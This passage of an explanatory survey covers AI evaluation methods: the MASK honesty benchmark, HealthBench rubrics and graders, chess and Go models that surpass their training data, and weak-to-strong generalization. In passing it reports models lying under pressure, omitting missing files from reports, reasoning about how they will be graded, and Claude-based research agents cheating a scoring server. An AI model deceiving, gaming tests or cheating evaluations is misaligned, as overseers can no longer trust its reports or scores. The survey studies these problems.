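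MASK depends on language models having beliefs, which is a controversial idea. Ren and colleagues avoid most of the philosophical question by defining a belief as a consistent answer given without pressure. But a model's answer could change under pressure because the prompt leads it to use different information or because it treats the request as role-play. The researchers excluded obviously fictional scenarios for this reason, but they relied on the remaining scenarios to make an intention to deceive plausible and didn't check separately whether each model had one.

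The lie rates also don't measure how often models lie in ordinary use, because one of the filters kept only examples that had led an AI model to give a deceptive answer. A lie rate of 27% means that Claude lied in 27% of situations chosen to produce lies. The rates are still useful for comparing models, although the selection may have raised them more for models similar to the one used for filtering.

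MASK covers only false statements, not misleading omissions. If a model finishes a report without mentioning that an important file was missing, as OpenAI has found its newer models sometimes do, there is no statement to compare with the model's belief. The automatic marking also makes mistakes. On 150 examples, its final verdicts agreed with the researchers' hand labels 86.4% of the time.

Newer models may also recognize that they are being tested. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes "verbalized metagaming", in which a model reasons about how its answer will be graded. It warns that a model that shows no failures in a test may still be unreliable in other settings. MASK would have trouble detecting a model that is honest only when it thinks it is being tested.

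### Whose values, and who does the grading?

Physicians decide what goes into a HealthBench rubric and how much each point is worth, so their values affect the scores. If they had given 5 points instead of 10 for urgent care in the example of the feverish baby, and −3 instead of −8 for advice to wait, answers A and B would both have scored 7/15, or 47%, even though one is safe and the other dangerous.

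A benchmark's topics also reflect its authors' priorities. InclusionMed's five benchmarks, including HealthBench Professional, contain 2,331 criteria. Of these, 52% concern medical accuracy and only about 1% concern adapting advice to local circumstances and resources. Of the tasks whose country could be determined, 94% were set in the United States. A model could do well on these tests and still recommend scans or medicines that a rural clinic doesn't have.

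Defenders of rubrics can reply that every method of evaluation involves values, and a rubric at least makes them visible. A critic can look up how many points urgent care is worth and recalculate the scores with different weights, which isn't possible with a simple vote for the better answer. Specific criteria may also make graders a little more consistent. In EuroExec, two experts who ranked the same answers by preference put about 67% of pairs in the same order (a Kendall's τ of 0.34, ignoring ties). Rankings based on their checklist marks agreed on about 72% (0.43). The improvement is small, and the remaining disagreement shows that experts can differ even about whether an answer covers a stated point.

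Changing the grader can change a score by more than the gap between leading models. *MDIA* (Cruz and Rey-Blanco, 2026) tested a medical system built from Google's Gemini models on HealthBench Professional. One version scored 58.5 with GPT-5 as the grader and 66.0 with Gemini 2.5 Pro. The Gemini grader may give higher scores to answers from its own model family, or it may give higher scores in general, and results from one system aren't enough to tell which.

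Scores also depend on how the evaluator presents the conversation. In 115 of the 525 cases, the user sends more than one message, but a commonly used testing program passes on only the last. When Cruz and Rey-Blanco supplied the whole conversation, the same system's score with the GPT-5 grader rose from 52.2 to 58.5. Published scores are therefore comparable only if they come from the same grader and testing program.

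### Training to the rubric

Developers can improve a score by building a better system or by learning what the rubric rewards. Cruz and Rey-Blanco, whose company sells the software underlying MDIA, probably did some of both. They looked at which criteria MDIA failed and in which specialties, then added specialist instructions for the three areas where they expected the largest gains. They also set a target length of 2,000 to 3,000 characters, close to where the length penalty begins. The final version scored 62.7 with OpenAI's official grader, compared with 59.0 for ChatGPT for Clinicians.

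Some of these changes, such as searching the medical literature and checking for dangerous combinations of drugs and symptoms, could help real patients. But the developers chose their changes using the same 525 cases on which they reported the final score. Without a separate set of cases, nobody can tell how much of the improvement would carry over to new questions.

OpenAI's position raises a similar concern because the more than 260 physicians who help shape ChatGPT's behaviour also give feedback that becomes evaluation criteria. Even if OpenAI never trained on the benchmark's conversations, its models could have an advantage from learning the preferences of the people who wrote the test. Any such advantage seems to have been small in April 2026, when GPT-5.4 scored 48.1 on HealthBench Professional and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 scored 47.0.

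Evaluators usually guard against models learning the test by keeping some questions private. Ren and colleagues withheld 500 of MASK's examples to detect models that had learned the public ones. The InclusionMed Collaboration wrote a private test with 312 diagnostic cases, though it adapted them from published case reports that models may have seen. Private questions don't help if a model has learned the general style that graders like, so evaluators also need people who didn't write the rubric to review answers blind, as in the Nature Medicine study.

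### Pass marks set in advance

A rubric average of 60% doesn't show how many answers are good enough to use. To count those, evaluators need a pass mark. In EuroExec, an answer passes if it covers at least 60% of its checklist and graders give it an average of at least 3 out of 5 on general qualities such as reasoning. Unlike a win rate, a model's pass rate is an absolute score. It depends only on the model's own answers and this standard, so adding a stronger competitor doesn't change it, and in principle every model could pass every question or fail them all.

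Evaluators should set the pass mark before anyone sees the results, because choosing it afterwards would let them make the same work look nearly ready for use or far from it. PhysicianBench, another of the tests in InclusionMed, has 100 tasks that involve working with patients' electronic records, with 670 checks in total. A model succeeds at a task only if it passes every check for that task. Gemini 4 Argon passed about 90% of the checks but only 59% of the tasks.

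A pass mark fixed in advance doesn't change when a new model joins the comparison, but it still depends on the people who chose it and on the questions they applied it to. EuroExec kept only questions on which Claude Haiku 4.5 covered at most 60% of the checklist, the same percentage that an answer needs to pass. Filtering the questions against a stronger model would have made the same pass mark harder to reach.

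Two absolute scores for the same product can be far apart. ChatGPT for Clinicians scored 59.0 on HealthBench Professional, which was deliberately built to include many difficult cases. Before its launch, physicians tried it in 6,924 conversations from their everyday clinical work and rated 99.6% of its responses safe and accurate. Both figures could be correct, since the cases and the standards were different. A hospital that wants to use either figure needs to know what the physicians counted as a pass and how closely the cases resemble its own. It could also have its own clinicians write criteria for a sample of the same conversations, to see how much the score depends on which experts set the standard.

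## Chess and Go programs that outplay the players they learned from

In chess and Go, the rules determine who wins, so evaluators don't need experts to set a standard. A program that learned by imitating people can play rated games, and the results show whether it has become stronger than those people. Ratings work like the Elo scores used for chatbots, so a player rated 450 points above an opponent should score about 93% of the possible points against them.

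In *Transcendence*, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024) trained three chess models only on games by weak players. Two became stronger than the best players they had learned from. The paper calls this transcendence, which it defines as scoring higher on average than the best expert who contributed to the training data.

### Chess models trained on weak players

The researchers took training games from about a billion games that people played in 2023 on Lichess, a free chess website. They set player-rating caps of 1,000, 1,300 and 1,500, and trained a separate small transformer (the type of network behind chatbots) on the games below each cap. The models learned to predict the next character in the written record of a game. Their training data did not include the rules, the board positions or the players' ratings.

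Zhang and colleagues rated the models by having each one play 100 games against each of three levels of Stockfish, a strong chess program. They repeated this at different temperatures. At a temperature of 1, a model plays each move as often as it predicts the people in its data would. Lower temperatures shift play towards the more likely moves, and close to zero the model always plays the most likely one.

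At a temperature of 0.001, the model capped at 1,000 reached a rating of about 1,450, and the model capped at 1,300 reached about 1,500. Both surpassed their caps only at low temperatures. The model capped at 1,500 did not surpass its cap at any temperature.

The table shows how temperature affected the 1,000 model's moves in 100 games against the weakest of the three Stockfish levels. Stockfish itself estimated the chances of winning.

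| Temperature | Average chance of winning | Played Stockfish's best move | Played one of its top five |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 37.8% | 22.6% | 56.3% |
| 0.75 | 38.8% | 25.1% | 60.4% |
| 0.001 | 40.0% | 29.6% | 66.9% |

The gain of about two percentage points matters more than its size suggests, because it is an average over every move and a game lasted about 38 moves. In some positions the gain was over five points. Weak players often play reasonably until they make one serious blunder, so a model can improve a lot by avoiding blunders in a few important positions.

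### Why the most common move can beat every player

A model that imitates a group perfectly learns the average of its members' choices. If it then plays moves as often as they do, its expected quality is also their average:

**model's quality at temperature 1 = (Q₁ + Q₂ + … + Qₖ) / k ≤ best player's quality,**

where Q₁ to Qₖ are the qualities of the k players. Imitation alone therefore can't beat the best player.

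Lowering the temperature makes the model play the players' most common move more often. A temperature of τ raises each move's probability to the power 1/τ, then rescales the results to add up to 100%. Suppose that in position 1, 60% of players find the best move and the rest split evenly among four bad ones. In position 2, 60% of players make the same blunder and 40% find the best move. The table shows how often the model plays the best move.

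| Temperature | Position 1: errors scatter | Position 2: errors coincide |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 40% |
| 0.5 | 90% | 31% |
| 0.25 | 99.7% | 16% |
| Close to 0 | 100% | 0% |

If the two kinds of position are equally common, the model and the average player both find the best move half the time. If 90% of positions are of the first kind, the model finds the best move 90% of the time and the average player 58%.

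The best move only has to be more common than any other single move. Suppose two players each find it 40% of the time, and otherwise one always makes one blunder and the other always makes a different one. Averaged over both players, the best move gets 40% and each blunder gets 30%. The model plays the most common move, so it always plays the best one, even though both players usually get it wrong.

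Zhang and colleagues prove that a model can beat all its experts at low temperatures exactly when always choosing the experts' most common answer would beat them. They give two cases. In the first, a single expert knows the best answer but sometimes picks at random, so its most common answer is still the best one. In the second, several experts each play perfectly in some positions and guess in the rest. Suppose there are 30 legal moves and ten experts, each of whom knows the best move in a different tenth of the positions. Each expert finds the best move in 13% of positions (10% from knowledge and 3% from luck). In any position, one expert knows the best move and nine guess, so the best move gets 13% of the probability and every other move gets 3%, which means the model always finds the best move at low temperatures.

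The theorem assumes unlimited data, a model that fits the data perfectly, and experts who contribute equally in every position. It also assumes that every test position could occur in training. Real chess doesn't satisfy the last assumption. Most positions after about move 15 are new, so the model has to generalize from similar ones.

### Why the third model didn't improve

Zhang and colleagues suggest that the games below 1,500 were not diverse enough. They think a player rated 1,000 resembles a 1,500 player who makes random mistakes, but a 1,500 player doesn't resemble a 2,000 player who makes random mistakes. They measured how widely players' moves varied in about 3,000 common positions from each set of games. As the researchers had predicted, moves varied most in the set with the 1,000 cap and least in the set with the 1,500 cap.

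This is weak evidence, because the common positions came mostly from openings and endgames, and varied moves help only if the best move is still the most common. Another possible explanation is that about 1,500 was the limit for a small network that isn't given the board position, since the two successful models also stopped there. Training a larger network on the same games would help separate the two explanations.

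Zhang and colleagues also found that lower temperatures improved language models' answers to questions about Wikipedia articles. That doesn't show that the models beat the people who wrote their training text, because nobody measured how well those people would have answered. The researchers add that removing errors is not evidence that a model can find solutions no human expert could have devised.

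### Three ways to outperform a group of experts

Abreu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *A Taxonomy of Transcendence*, describe three ways in which a model can outperform everyone it learned from:

- In skill denoising, experts make different mistakes, and the most common answer is right.
- In skill selection, experts know about different subjects, and the model learns each subject mainly from the people who know it.
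- In skill generalization, the model combines what different experts know to answer a question that none of them could.

To test these, the researchers built a set of about 54,500 facts about invented people and places, such as "The place of death of Glimmerhold is Galadron Abyss". Each simulated expert had its own version of the facts, usually with errors, and wrote paragraphs based on it. The researchers trained language models on these paragraphs, then asked the models to complete sentences about the facts.

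In the denoising test, each expert knew a random 20% of the facts and had a random false belief about each of the others. After training on 100 experts, GPT-2 answered over 80% of questions correctly when it always gave its most likely answer. For a typical fact, about 20 experts give the right answer and the other 80 give many different wrong ones, so the right answer is usually the most common one. When GPT-2 sampled its answers at a temperature of 1, its accuracy was close to the experts' 20%.

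Skill selection can work even without a low temperature, because experts no longer contribute equally to every subject. Suppose a lawyer and a cryptographer are each right 90% of the time in their own field and 30% in the other's, and each writes 90% of the text about their own field. A model that imitates this text is right 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.3 = 84% of the time in both fields. Each expert averages only 60% across the two. For two experts A and B, Abreu and colleagues prove that imitation can beat both only if

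**the average of (A's quality − B's quality) × (A's share of the text − B's share) is positive,**

where the average covers all the test questions. The better expert on a question must therefore tend to write more about it.

In the experiment, each expert knew 1% or 10% of the facts, concentrated in certain topics. The model's accuracy was nearly perfect when enough experts wrote mainly about what they knew. Abreu and colleagues present selection as a solution when non-experts share misconceptions. But their simulated experts again seem to have made random errors, so voting may have contributed to the result. *Imitating the Imperfect* (2026) instead trains a scoring model to estimate who is reliable, and includes a test with six demonstrators who make the best choice only 5% to 15% of the time.

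Skill generalization was harder. A question might ask who governs the place where Glimmerhold died, when one expert knows only where Glimmerhold died and another knows only who governs that place. Abreu and colleagues trained a model with 1 billion parameters on the individual facts and on 80,000 two-step questions that a single expert could answer. The model then answered 34% of the questions that no expert could, compared with 20% for a simple guessing rule. More varied wording raised this to 37%, and letting the model name the intermediate place first raised it to over 60%. Abreu and colleagues point out that naming the place first turns the task into skill selection, because some expert knows the answer to each step.

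They also give a theoretical reason why a model should learn to combine facts. Memorizing every two-step example takes one entry per example, while combining facts takes one entry per fact plus a fixed cost. If training favors simple solutions, the model should therefore combine facts once the examples outnumber the facts by more than that fixed cost. The experiment had 80,000 examples and 54,500 facts, yet the model failed on most questions. Either the fixed cost is large or real training doesn't reliably find the simplest solution.

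### How AlphaGo Zero learned without human games

Abreu and colleagues acknowledge that their three routes don't cover discovering skills that no expert has. AlphaGo Zero, a Go program that DeepMind announced in 2017, did this by learning from games against itself. Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, in *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, describe a cycle of four steps:

1. A neural network, initially random, gives each possible move a probability and predicts who will win.
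2. A search uses the network to explore 1,600 continuations, which usually leads to a better choice of move than the network's own.
3. The program plays both sides with this search until the game ends, and the rules determine the winner.
4. Training adjusts the network to match the search's move probabilities and predict the actual winner, and the cycle starts again.

The training loss is

**(z − v)² − Σ π log p + a penalty for large weights,**

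where z is the actual result (+1 or −1), v is the predicted result, π is the search's probability for a move and p is the network's. The middle term is the same cross-entropy used in distillation, with the search as the teacher. As the network improves, so does the search, which keeps the teacher ahead of the student.

For comparison, Silver and colleagues trained a network of the same design to predict moves in games played by human amateurs. The table shows how well the networks predicted professionals' moves and the winners of their games.

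| Network | Professional moves predicted | Error in predicting winners |
|---|---|---|
| Trained on human games | 54.3% | 0.207 |
| Trained by self-play for 3 days | 49.0% | 0.177 |
| Larger network, self-play for 40 days | 51.3% | 0.180 |

The self-play program beat the human-trained one within its first 24 hours of training, although its network predicted human moves less accurately. After three days, it beat the version of AlphaGo that had defeated the champion Lee Sedol in 2016 by 100–0. The larger self-play program won 89–11 against AlphaGo Master, which used human data and had beaten top professionals 60–0 online.

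The self-play networks were also better at predicting who would win professional games. (This comes from the paper's figures, which one sentence in its text contradicts.) They had learned more about which positions were good, even though they were worse at predicting a professional's next move.

### Move prediction as a measure of strength

Accuracy at predicting human moves can still be a useful guide to strength among programs that all learn by imitation. The original AlphaGo paper (Silver, 2016) reports that a network trained on expert games predicted 57.0% of expert moves, and that small gains in accuracy among such networks produced large gains in strength. The next stage of training used self-play to pursue what the paper calls "the correct goal of winning games, rather than maximizing predictive accuracy".

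Comparing programs by how often they match human moves becomes unreliable when the programs differ in design or training. When Silver and colleagues merged AlphaGo's separate networks for choosing moves and predicting winners into one, move prediction became slightly less accurate, but the program's rating rose by about 600 points. *Aligning Superhuman AI with Human Behavior* (2020) found that one version of the chess program Leela matched 40% of human moves whether the players were rated 1,100, 1,500 or 1,900. An evaluator couldn't tell from these match rates which group was closest to Leela in strength.

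A program can become both stronger and more human-like. *Modeling Strong and Human-Like Gameplay with KL-Regularized Search* (2021) added search to models that imitated human players, but kept the search's choices close to the models' own. In both chess and Go, many settings improved both playing strength and the prediction of human moves. With some settings, the program won over 90% of its games against the original model while also predicting human moves better.

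The benefit of adding search results may depend on how strong the human players are. *Matilda* (2026) found that they helped to predict professionals' moves in Go but made almost no difference for amateurs. This may be because professionals more often find the moves that a search recommends. As in distillation, agreement with the reference is stronger evidence of quality when the reference is better.

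### What game results can and can't show

Although each game has a definite winner, a program's rating depends on its opponents. Silver and colleagues included matches against human champions when they calculated ratings, because using only games between versions of a program would have made the ratings unrealistically high. *ELF OpenGo* (2019), an open program based on DeepMind's methods, won all 20 of its games against top professionals. If those games were independent and equally difficult, its chance of winning each was probably at least 86%.

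A very high rating doesn't guarantee a win against every opponent. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022) estimated that one version of the Go program KataGo would rate about 4,500, over 600 points above the best human. The estimate relies on the assumption that strength against one opponent carries over to others, but the paper's main finding is that programs designed to exploit KataGo's weaknesses could beat it.

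AlphaGo Zero eventually preferred some corner sequences that human players hadn't known, and an answer key based on professional games would have marked them wrong. Its developers could trust these moves because the program kept winning. Most work that people give to chatbots doesn't produce a winner. Feedback can also be slower. AlphaGo Zero played 4.9 million games in its first three days, while a doctor who gives unusual advice may have to wait months to learn whether it helped one patient.

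Developers can use a judge's preference instead of a game result, but the model also learns to exploit the judge's mistakes. Automatic tests for computer programs are more like the rules of Go, though the audits of SWE-bench showed that tests can be wrong too.

A model can use the most common answer without knowing any results, but someone still has to check whether that answer is right. In each example position above, 60% of players choose the same move, and a chess program can show that this move is the best one in one position and a blunder in the other. If a chatbot's training text mostly supports the false claim that people can see the Great Wall from the Moon, lowering the temperature will make the chatbot repeat it more consistently. Adding other models' answers may not help, since models often share mistakes, and a weaker model used as a teacher can likewise pass on its consistent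 errors.

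## Strong models trained on a weaker model's labels

In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, Burns, Izmailov and colleagues at OpenAI (2023) trained strong language models on the answers of much weaker ones. Distillation usually goes the other way, from a strong teacher to a weaker student. The strong models nearly always became more accurate than the models that had labelled their training data, an effect the paper calls weak-to-strong generalization. The experiments stand in for a future in which people have to train models whose work they can't reliably check.

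### The supervisor, the student and the ceiling

Each experiment uses three models:

1. The researchers fine-tune a small model on true labels. This is the weak supervisor.
2. The supervisor labels new examples, making some mistakes, and the researchers fine-tune a large model on these weak labels. This is the strong student.
3. The researchers fine-tune another copy of the large model on true labels. Its accuracy, the ceiling, estimates how well the student could have done with perfect supervision.

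They then calculate the performance gap recovered, or PGR:

**PGR = (student's accuracy − supervisor's accuracy) / (ceiling − supervisor's accuracy)**

If the supervisor is right 60% of the time, the student 75% and the ceiling model 90%, the PGR is 15/30, or one half. A negative PGR means the student is worse than its supervisor, 0 means it is equally good, and 1 means it is as good as if it had learned from true labels.

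Measuring all three accuracies requires true labels, and so does training the ceiling model. In the situation the experiment simulates, nobody would have those labels. Burns and colleagues used them to study the problem and consulted them many times while developing their methods, though they kept GPT-4 and about half of the language tasks out of this process. When they stopped training at the point where the student did best against true labels, the PGR on language tasks was 10 points higher than when they chose the stopping point using weak labels. They don't count stopping based on true labels as a valid method, because a developer without those labels couldn't use it.

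### Results on three kinds of task

The models belonged to the GPT-4 family, and pretraining the largest took about ten million times as much computing power as pretraining the smallest. The first kind of task consisted of 22 sets of yes/no language questions, on subjects such as ethics, common sense and the sentiment of a text. Students recovered more than 20% of the gap even with very weak supervisors, and the largest students often recovered more than half.

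In the second task, chess puzzles, the models had to find the best first move. Students recovered more than 40% of the gap when the supervisor was not much smaller than the student, but almost none of it with the smallest supervisors. Training on labels from very weak supervisors made some large students worse than the same model with no training on puzzles. Training in several steps, with each student labelling puzzles for a slightly larger one, improved the results.

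The third task was reward modelling, in which a model learns to predict which of two chatbot answers a human rater preferred. Students usually recovered only about 10% of the gap, and almost never more than 20%. First training the student on the text of the conversations, without the raters' preferences, raised the share recovered by 10 to 20 percentage points. Developers use reward models to train chatbots, so this task is the closest of the three to current practice. Burns and colleagues concluded that training on human feedback will probably work poorly for superhuman models without new methods.

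The "true" labels in this task were human preferences, so the PGR measures how well the students recovered the raters' preferences, which may differ from how well the students judged the answers.

### Why the student doesn't copy every mistake

A student model can outperform its supervisor if it already knows how to do the task. Suppose a fluent French speaker studies French sentences that a beginner has marked as right or wrong. She soon works out that the task is to spot grammatical mistakes, and then does it better than the beginner. In the same way, a pretrained model can learn from weak labels which of its abilities to use.

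Burns and colleagues found some evidence for this inside the models. Training the large model on weak labels, despite their mistakes, made the right answers easier to extract from its internal representations. A simple classifier trained on those representations with true labels was right 72% of the time before the weak-label training, and the same kind of classifier was right 78% of the time afterward. Fine-tuning the whole model on true labels gave 82%.

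The supervisor's mistakes must also be hard for the student to reproduce. Burns and colleagues tested this on science questions with artificial supervisors. Some supervisors used only part of the information available to the student, so the student could reproduce their answers exactly and hardly improved on them. Others were equally accurate but made their mistakes at random. Their students became much more accurate than the supervisors, because scattered errors tend to cancel out, as they did for the chess models trained on weak players.

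The researchers then made the supervisor's labels trivially easy to copy by adding them to the text of every question. The average PGR on the language tasks fell from about 0.2 to 0.002. The gain therefore depends heavily on what kind of mistakes the supervisor makes, as well as how many.

Larger students have more capacity to copy their supervisors, but they agreed with them less than smaller students did, especially on questions the supervisor got wrong. On a yes/no question, a student that disagrees with a wrong supervisor must be right. Lower agreement on the yes/no questions the supervisor got wrong is therefore the same as higher accuracy on them, and doesn't explain why the student improved.

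### The confidence loss

Ordinary training still pushes the student towards the supervisor's mistakes, and students copied some of them. Burns and colleagues reduced this with a confidence loss, which replaces the weak label with a mixture:

**target = (1 − α) × supervisor's probability of "yes" + α × student's own answer**

The student's answer counts as 1 for "yes" and 0 for "no". Suppose the supervisor gives "yes" a probability of 30% and the student answers "yes". Ordinary training would move the student towards 30%. With α = 0.5, the target is 0.5 × 0.3 + 0.5 × 1 = 65%, so the student can keep answering "yes". The researchers raised α from 0 to its full value, 0.5 or 0.75, over the first fifth of training. The supervisor has the most influence at the start, when the student is still learning the task.

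This raised the median PGR on language tasks from about 25% to nearly 80% with the smallest supervisor and the largest student. OpenAI's *Weak-to-strong generalization* reports that GPT-4, trained this way by a GPT-2-level model, typically performed between GPT-3 and GPT-3.5.

Agreement with the supervisor fell, mainly because the student copied fewer mistakes. In a few of the most successful cases, the student's agreement with its supervisor was lower than its accuracy. On yes/no questions, this happens exactly when the student corrects more than half of the supervisor's mistakes. In the earlier example, the supervisor is wrong on 40 of 100 questions and the student is right on 75. If the student corrects 20 mistakes and introduces 5, its accuracy and agreement are both 75%. If it corrects 25 and introduces 10, its accuracy is still 75% but its agreement falls to 65%.

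The confidence loss can also reinforce the student's own mistakes. *Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Lang, Huang and Li, 2026) used the small GPT-2 to supervise Qwen-14B, an open model with 14 billion parameters. The table gives accuracy, with the PGR in brackets.

| Test | Supervisor | Ordinary student | With confidence loss | Selective method | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SciQ (science) | 64.7% | 77.9% (0.46) | 82.2% (0.61) | 83.3% (0.65) | 93.4% |
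| BoolQ (yes/no questions) | 64.9% | 65.9% (0.04) | 62.2% (−0.11) | 68.6% (0.15) | 89.9% |
| CosmosQA (common sense) | 67.2% | 72.0% (0.21) | 73.4% (0.27) | 75.1% (0.35) | 89.7% |

On BoolQ, the confidence loss made the student worse than its supervisor. The selective method partly avoids this by training the student to estimate whether it can answer a question correctly, using true labels from a different set of questions. When the estimate is high, the student learns from its own answer; otherwise, it learns from the weak label, adjusted towards the labels of similar questions. This method did best on all three tests but recovered only 15% of the gap on BoolQ.

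These experiments also show that PGR is a poor measure of how good a student is. When Lang and colleagues replaced GPT-2 with a better supervisor, the ordinary student's accuracy on SciQ rose from 77.9% to 88.1%, but its PGR stayed at about 0.45.

Another way to use a few true labels is to predict which of the supervisor's answers are right. *Trust Functions* (2026) trains a small network to do this from the supervisor's internal states and gives the student only the labels that seem reliable. On multiple-choice questions, mathematics and chess puzzles, these students were nearly as accurate as students trained on true labels, and sometimes more accurate.

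### What filters out the supervisor's errors

Some theories attribute the gain to limits on what the student can represent. Li and Cai (2026), in *Accuracy Is Not Value*, analyse students that learn linearly, meaning that averaging two supervisors' labels gives the average of the two students they would have trained. For the simplest such student,

**student's error = error it would make with true labels + the part of the supervisor's error it can represent,**

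where errors are mean squared errors. Suppose a supervisor's error of 5 consists of one part of size 4 and another of size 1, and the student would have an error of 2 even with true labels. If the student can't represent the larger part, its error is 2 + 1 = 3, so it beats the supervisor. If it can't represent the smaller part, its error is 2 + 4 = 6. The supervisor is equally accurate in both cases.

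A less accurate supervisor can therefore be the better choice for a particular student if the student filters out most of its errors. Li and Cai also prove that weighting several supervisors by their own errors can be far from the best weighting for the student. Their exact formula doesn't cover ordinary fine-tuning of a large language model, which isn't linear, but Burns and colleagues had already used artificial supervisors to show that equally accurate labels can produce very different students.

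A student with the capacity to learn the supervisor's mistakes can also avoid them if training stops early enough. *From Linear to Nonlinear* (Oh, Song and Yun, 2025) describes how this could work in image recognition. Suppose a supervisor recognizes dogs by their faces but not by their tails. It correctly labels photos that show both, and from these the student can learn what a tail looks like. The student can then recognize dogs in photos that show only a tail, where the supervisor has to guess. The student learns these common features early, but with further training it also begins to fit the wrong labels. In a simulation with 20,000 examples and a supervisor that was 85% accurate, the student's accuracy rose to almost 100% and then fell.

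Zeinalpour and Najafi (2026), in *An Active-Bottleneck Mechanism for Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, review several other explanations, including stronger regularization, which, like stopping early, can keep the student from fitting the wrong labels. Their own explanation does not depend on either of these or on a more capable student. They study linear regression in which teacher and student have the same number of adjustable weights and both train until they fit their data completely. If the student is trained on as many examples as it has weights, it reproduces the teacher exactly, so it does no better. With fewer examples, it can copy only part of the teacher. It beats the teacher if that part contains enough of the real pattern and little of the noise, which happens only for certain numbers of examples.

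More weak labels can therefore make a student worse. Zeinalpour and Najafi cite Busbridge and colleagues (2025), who found that gains in language models eventually disappear as the number of teacher-labelled examples grows. But in a second model, where the student has more features than the teacher, Zeinalpour and Najafi show that extra labels can also help if the number of features limits the student.

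Oh and colleagues found a similar rise and fall when they trained a student to classify images of handwritten digits as odd or even. They had made some of the images almost invisible.

| Weakly labelled images | Supervisor's accuracy | Student's accuracy | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 86.1% | 84.6% | −1.4 |
| 1,000 | 85.9% | 88.3% | +2.4 |
| 1,500 | 86.4% | 88.5% | +2.0 |
| 2,000 | 86.7% | 87.4% | +0.8 |
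| 2,500 | 85.9% | 86.6% | +0.7 |

These are averages of only five runs, and the student's accuracy often varied by two or three points between runs. The gain at 1,000 images is fairly clear, but the later decline could be due to chance.

### Misleading clues in the data

A supervisor may rely on a spurious correlation, a clue that is often but not always right. For example, most photos of cows show pasture and most photos of camels show desert, so a classifier can learn to recognize the background instead of the animal. *Does Weak-to-strong Generalization Happen under Spurious Correlations?* (Liu, Dong and Lei, 2025) studies how a supervisor's reliance on such clues affects the student.

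Their result depends on how common exceptions, such as cows in a desert, are in the supervisor's training data and in the photos it labels for the student. In their model, if the exceptions are equally common in both, the student always beats the supervisor, provided it gets enough labels. If the shares differ, the gain tends to shrink as the difference grows, and the student may fail to improve even with unlimited labels. So the student can improve even when both sets of photos contain the same misleading clue. But a student that beats the supervisor could still misclassify many cows in deserts.

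Liu and colleagues improved the results by retraining the student on the examples it was most confident about. This worked across several image collections and ten pairs of models, and nobody had to label the exceptions.

### Do the experiments make the problem too easy?

Burns and colleagues raise two objections to their own work. The first is that the student may have seen the answers in pretraining. People discuss science, ethics and common sense online, so GPT-4 had probably seen material similar to many of the test questions. A superhuman model's most useful knowledge may be harder to bring out if nobody has written it down. SciQ, which Burns and colleagues give as an example of this problem, is also the test on which Lang and colleagues' students recovered the most. That fits the objection, though three tests are too few to establish it.

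In reply, the researchers used AlexNet, a 2012 image classifier, to supervise newer models called DINO, which had learned from images without category labels. AlexNet was 56.6% accurate, and the larger DINO student reached 64.2%. The student's ceiling was 74.9%, so its PGR was 0.42. This is good evidence that a student can outperform its supervisor without having seen labels in pretraining. It doesn't show that the same would happen with more complicated knowledge, such as whether a long computer program is safe.

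The second objection is that the supervisors' mistakes don't resemble human ones. Language models learn from vast amounts of human writing, so a future model may predict human mistakes very well. The results could then resemble those from the test in which copying was easy. In that test, the confidence loss still produced gains on a few tasks, but its average PGR was only about 0.05, compared with about 0.8 on the original tasks.

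Burns and colleagues accept that this may have inflated their results. They reply that their set-up at least lets researchers test methods now, and they suggest checking it by having people with limited knowledge, such as eight-year-olds, supervise today's strongest models. This is a reasonable defence of the experiments as a way to compare methods, but the PGRs shouldn't be used to predict how well human supervision of a superhuman model would work.

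### Telling a better student from a different one

A student that disagrees with its supervisor could be correcting mistakes or making new ones, and without true labels there is in general no way to tell which. Suppose a supervisor estimates house prices and adds £20,000 for a sea view, but the student can't tell which houses have one, so its estimates leave out the premium. The student is worse than its supervisor if buyers pay extra for the view and better if they don't, but each model's estimates are the same in both cases. Li and Cai construct a similar pair of cases and prove that no method without true labels can reliably tell them apart, however much unlabelled data it has.

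A small number of true labels can be enough, because experts need to check only a random sample of the disputed questions. Suppose the two models disagree on 25% of a large set of yes/no questions. Experts find the right answers to a random 100 of these, and the student is right on 80 and the supervisor on 20. The estimated gain is

**0.25 × (0.80 − 0.20) = 0.15,**

or 15 percentage points, with a margin of error of about 4. If the student had been right on only 50, there would be no evidence that it was better. To estimate how accurate either model is, experts must also check some questions on which the two agree, as they do when they correct a judge with a trusted sample.

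This works only if experts can answer the sampled questions. If they can answer only the easier ones, the result may not apply to the rest. For example, when Burns and colleagues trained models on correct solutions to easy chess puzzles, the models improved on average, but on the hardest puzzles they did no better than models without this training, and sometimes slightly worse. Evaluators can check answers to some hard questions in other ways, such as by using a chess program or waiting to see what happens. They can also look for contradictions in the student's answers, since two contradictory answers can't both be right, but this won't catch errors that are consistent with each other.

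The questions used for this check must be new, because developers can overfit a method to a test even if the student never trains on it. In Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers*, two people spent seven days improving earlier weak-to-strong methods on small Qwen models and reached a PGR of 0.23. AI agents based on Claude then reached 0.97 in five more days, for about $18,000. The agents could submit ideas to a server that returned a score, and Anthropic reports that they also found unexpected ways to cheat. According to The Decoder's *Claude beat human researchers on an alignment task*, the improvement did not carry over to a production model.

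## Distillation that aims past the teacher

Students of weak supervisors improved because they failed to copy some of their supervisors' mistakes. Several methods from 2026 deliberately set a target beyond the teacher. They measure how training changed a model, then push the student further in the same direction. Some of these students beat their teachers on mathematics and programming tests, but pushing further can also make a teacher's faults worse.

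### The student writes and the teacher scores

In the usual distillation of language models, the student learns from text that the teacher wrote. It gets little practice at continuing from its own mistakes, which it will have to do in use. In on-policy distillation, the student writes the answer and the teacher's probabilities determine a score for every token:

**score = log(teacher's probability) − log(student's probability)**

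Suppose the student writes a token that it gave a probability of 50%. If the teacher gives that token 80%, the score is ln(0.8/0.5) = +0.47, and training makes the token more likely. If the teacher gives it 5%, the score is −2.30, and training makes it less likely. Reinforcement learning usually provides a single reward at the end, such as 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, so it doesn't show which step went wrong. On-policy distillation gives feedback on every step, but that feedback depends on what the teacher would write, even when the teacher is wrong.

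Averaged over the student's own choices, this score is minus the reverse KL divergence. The KL divergence described earlier, Σ p log(p/q), is called forward KL, where p is the teacher's probability for a token and q is the student's. Reverse KL swaps the two:

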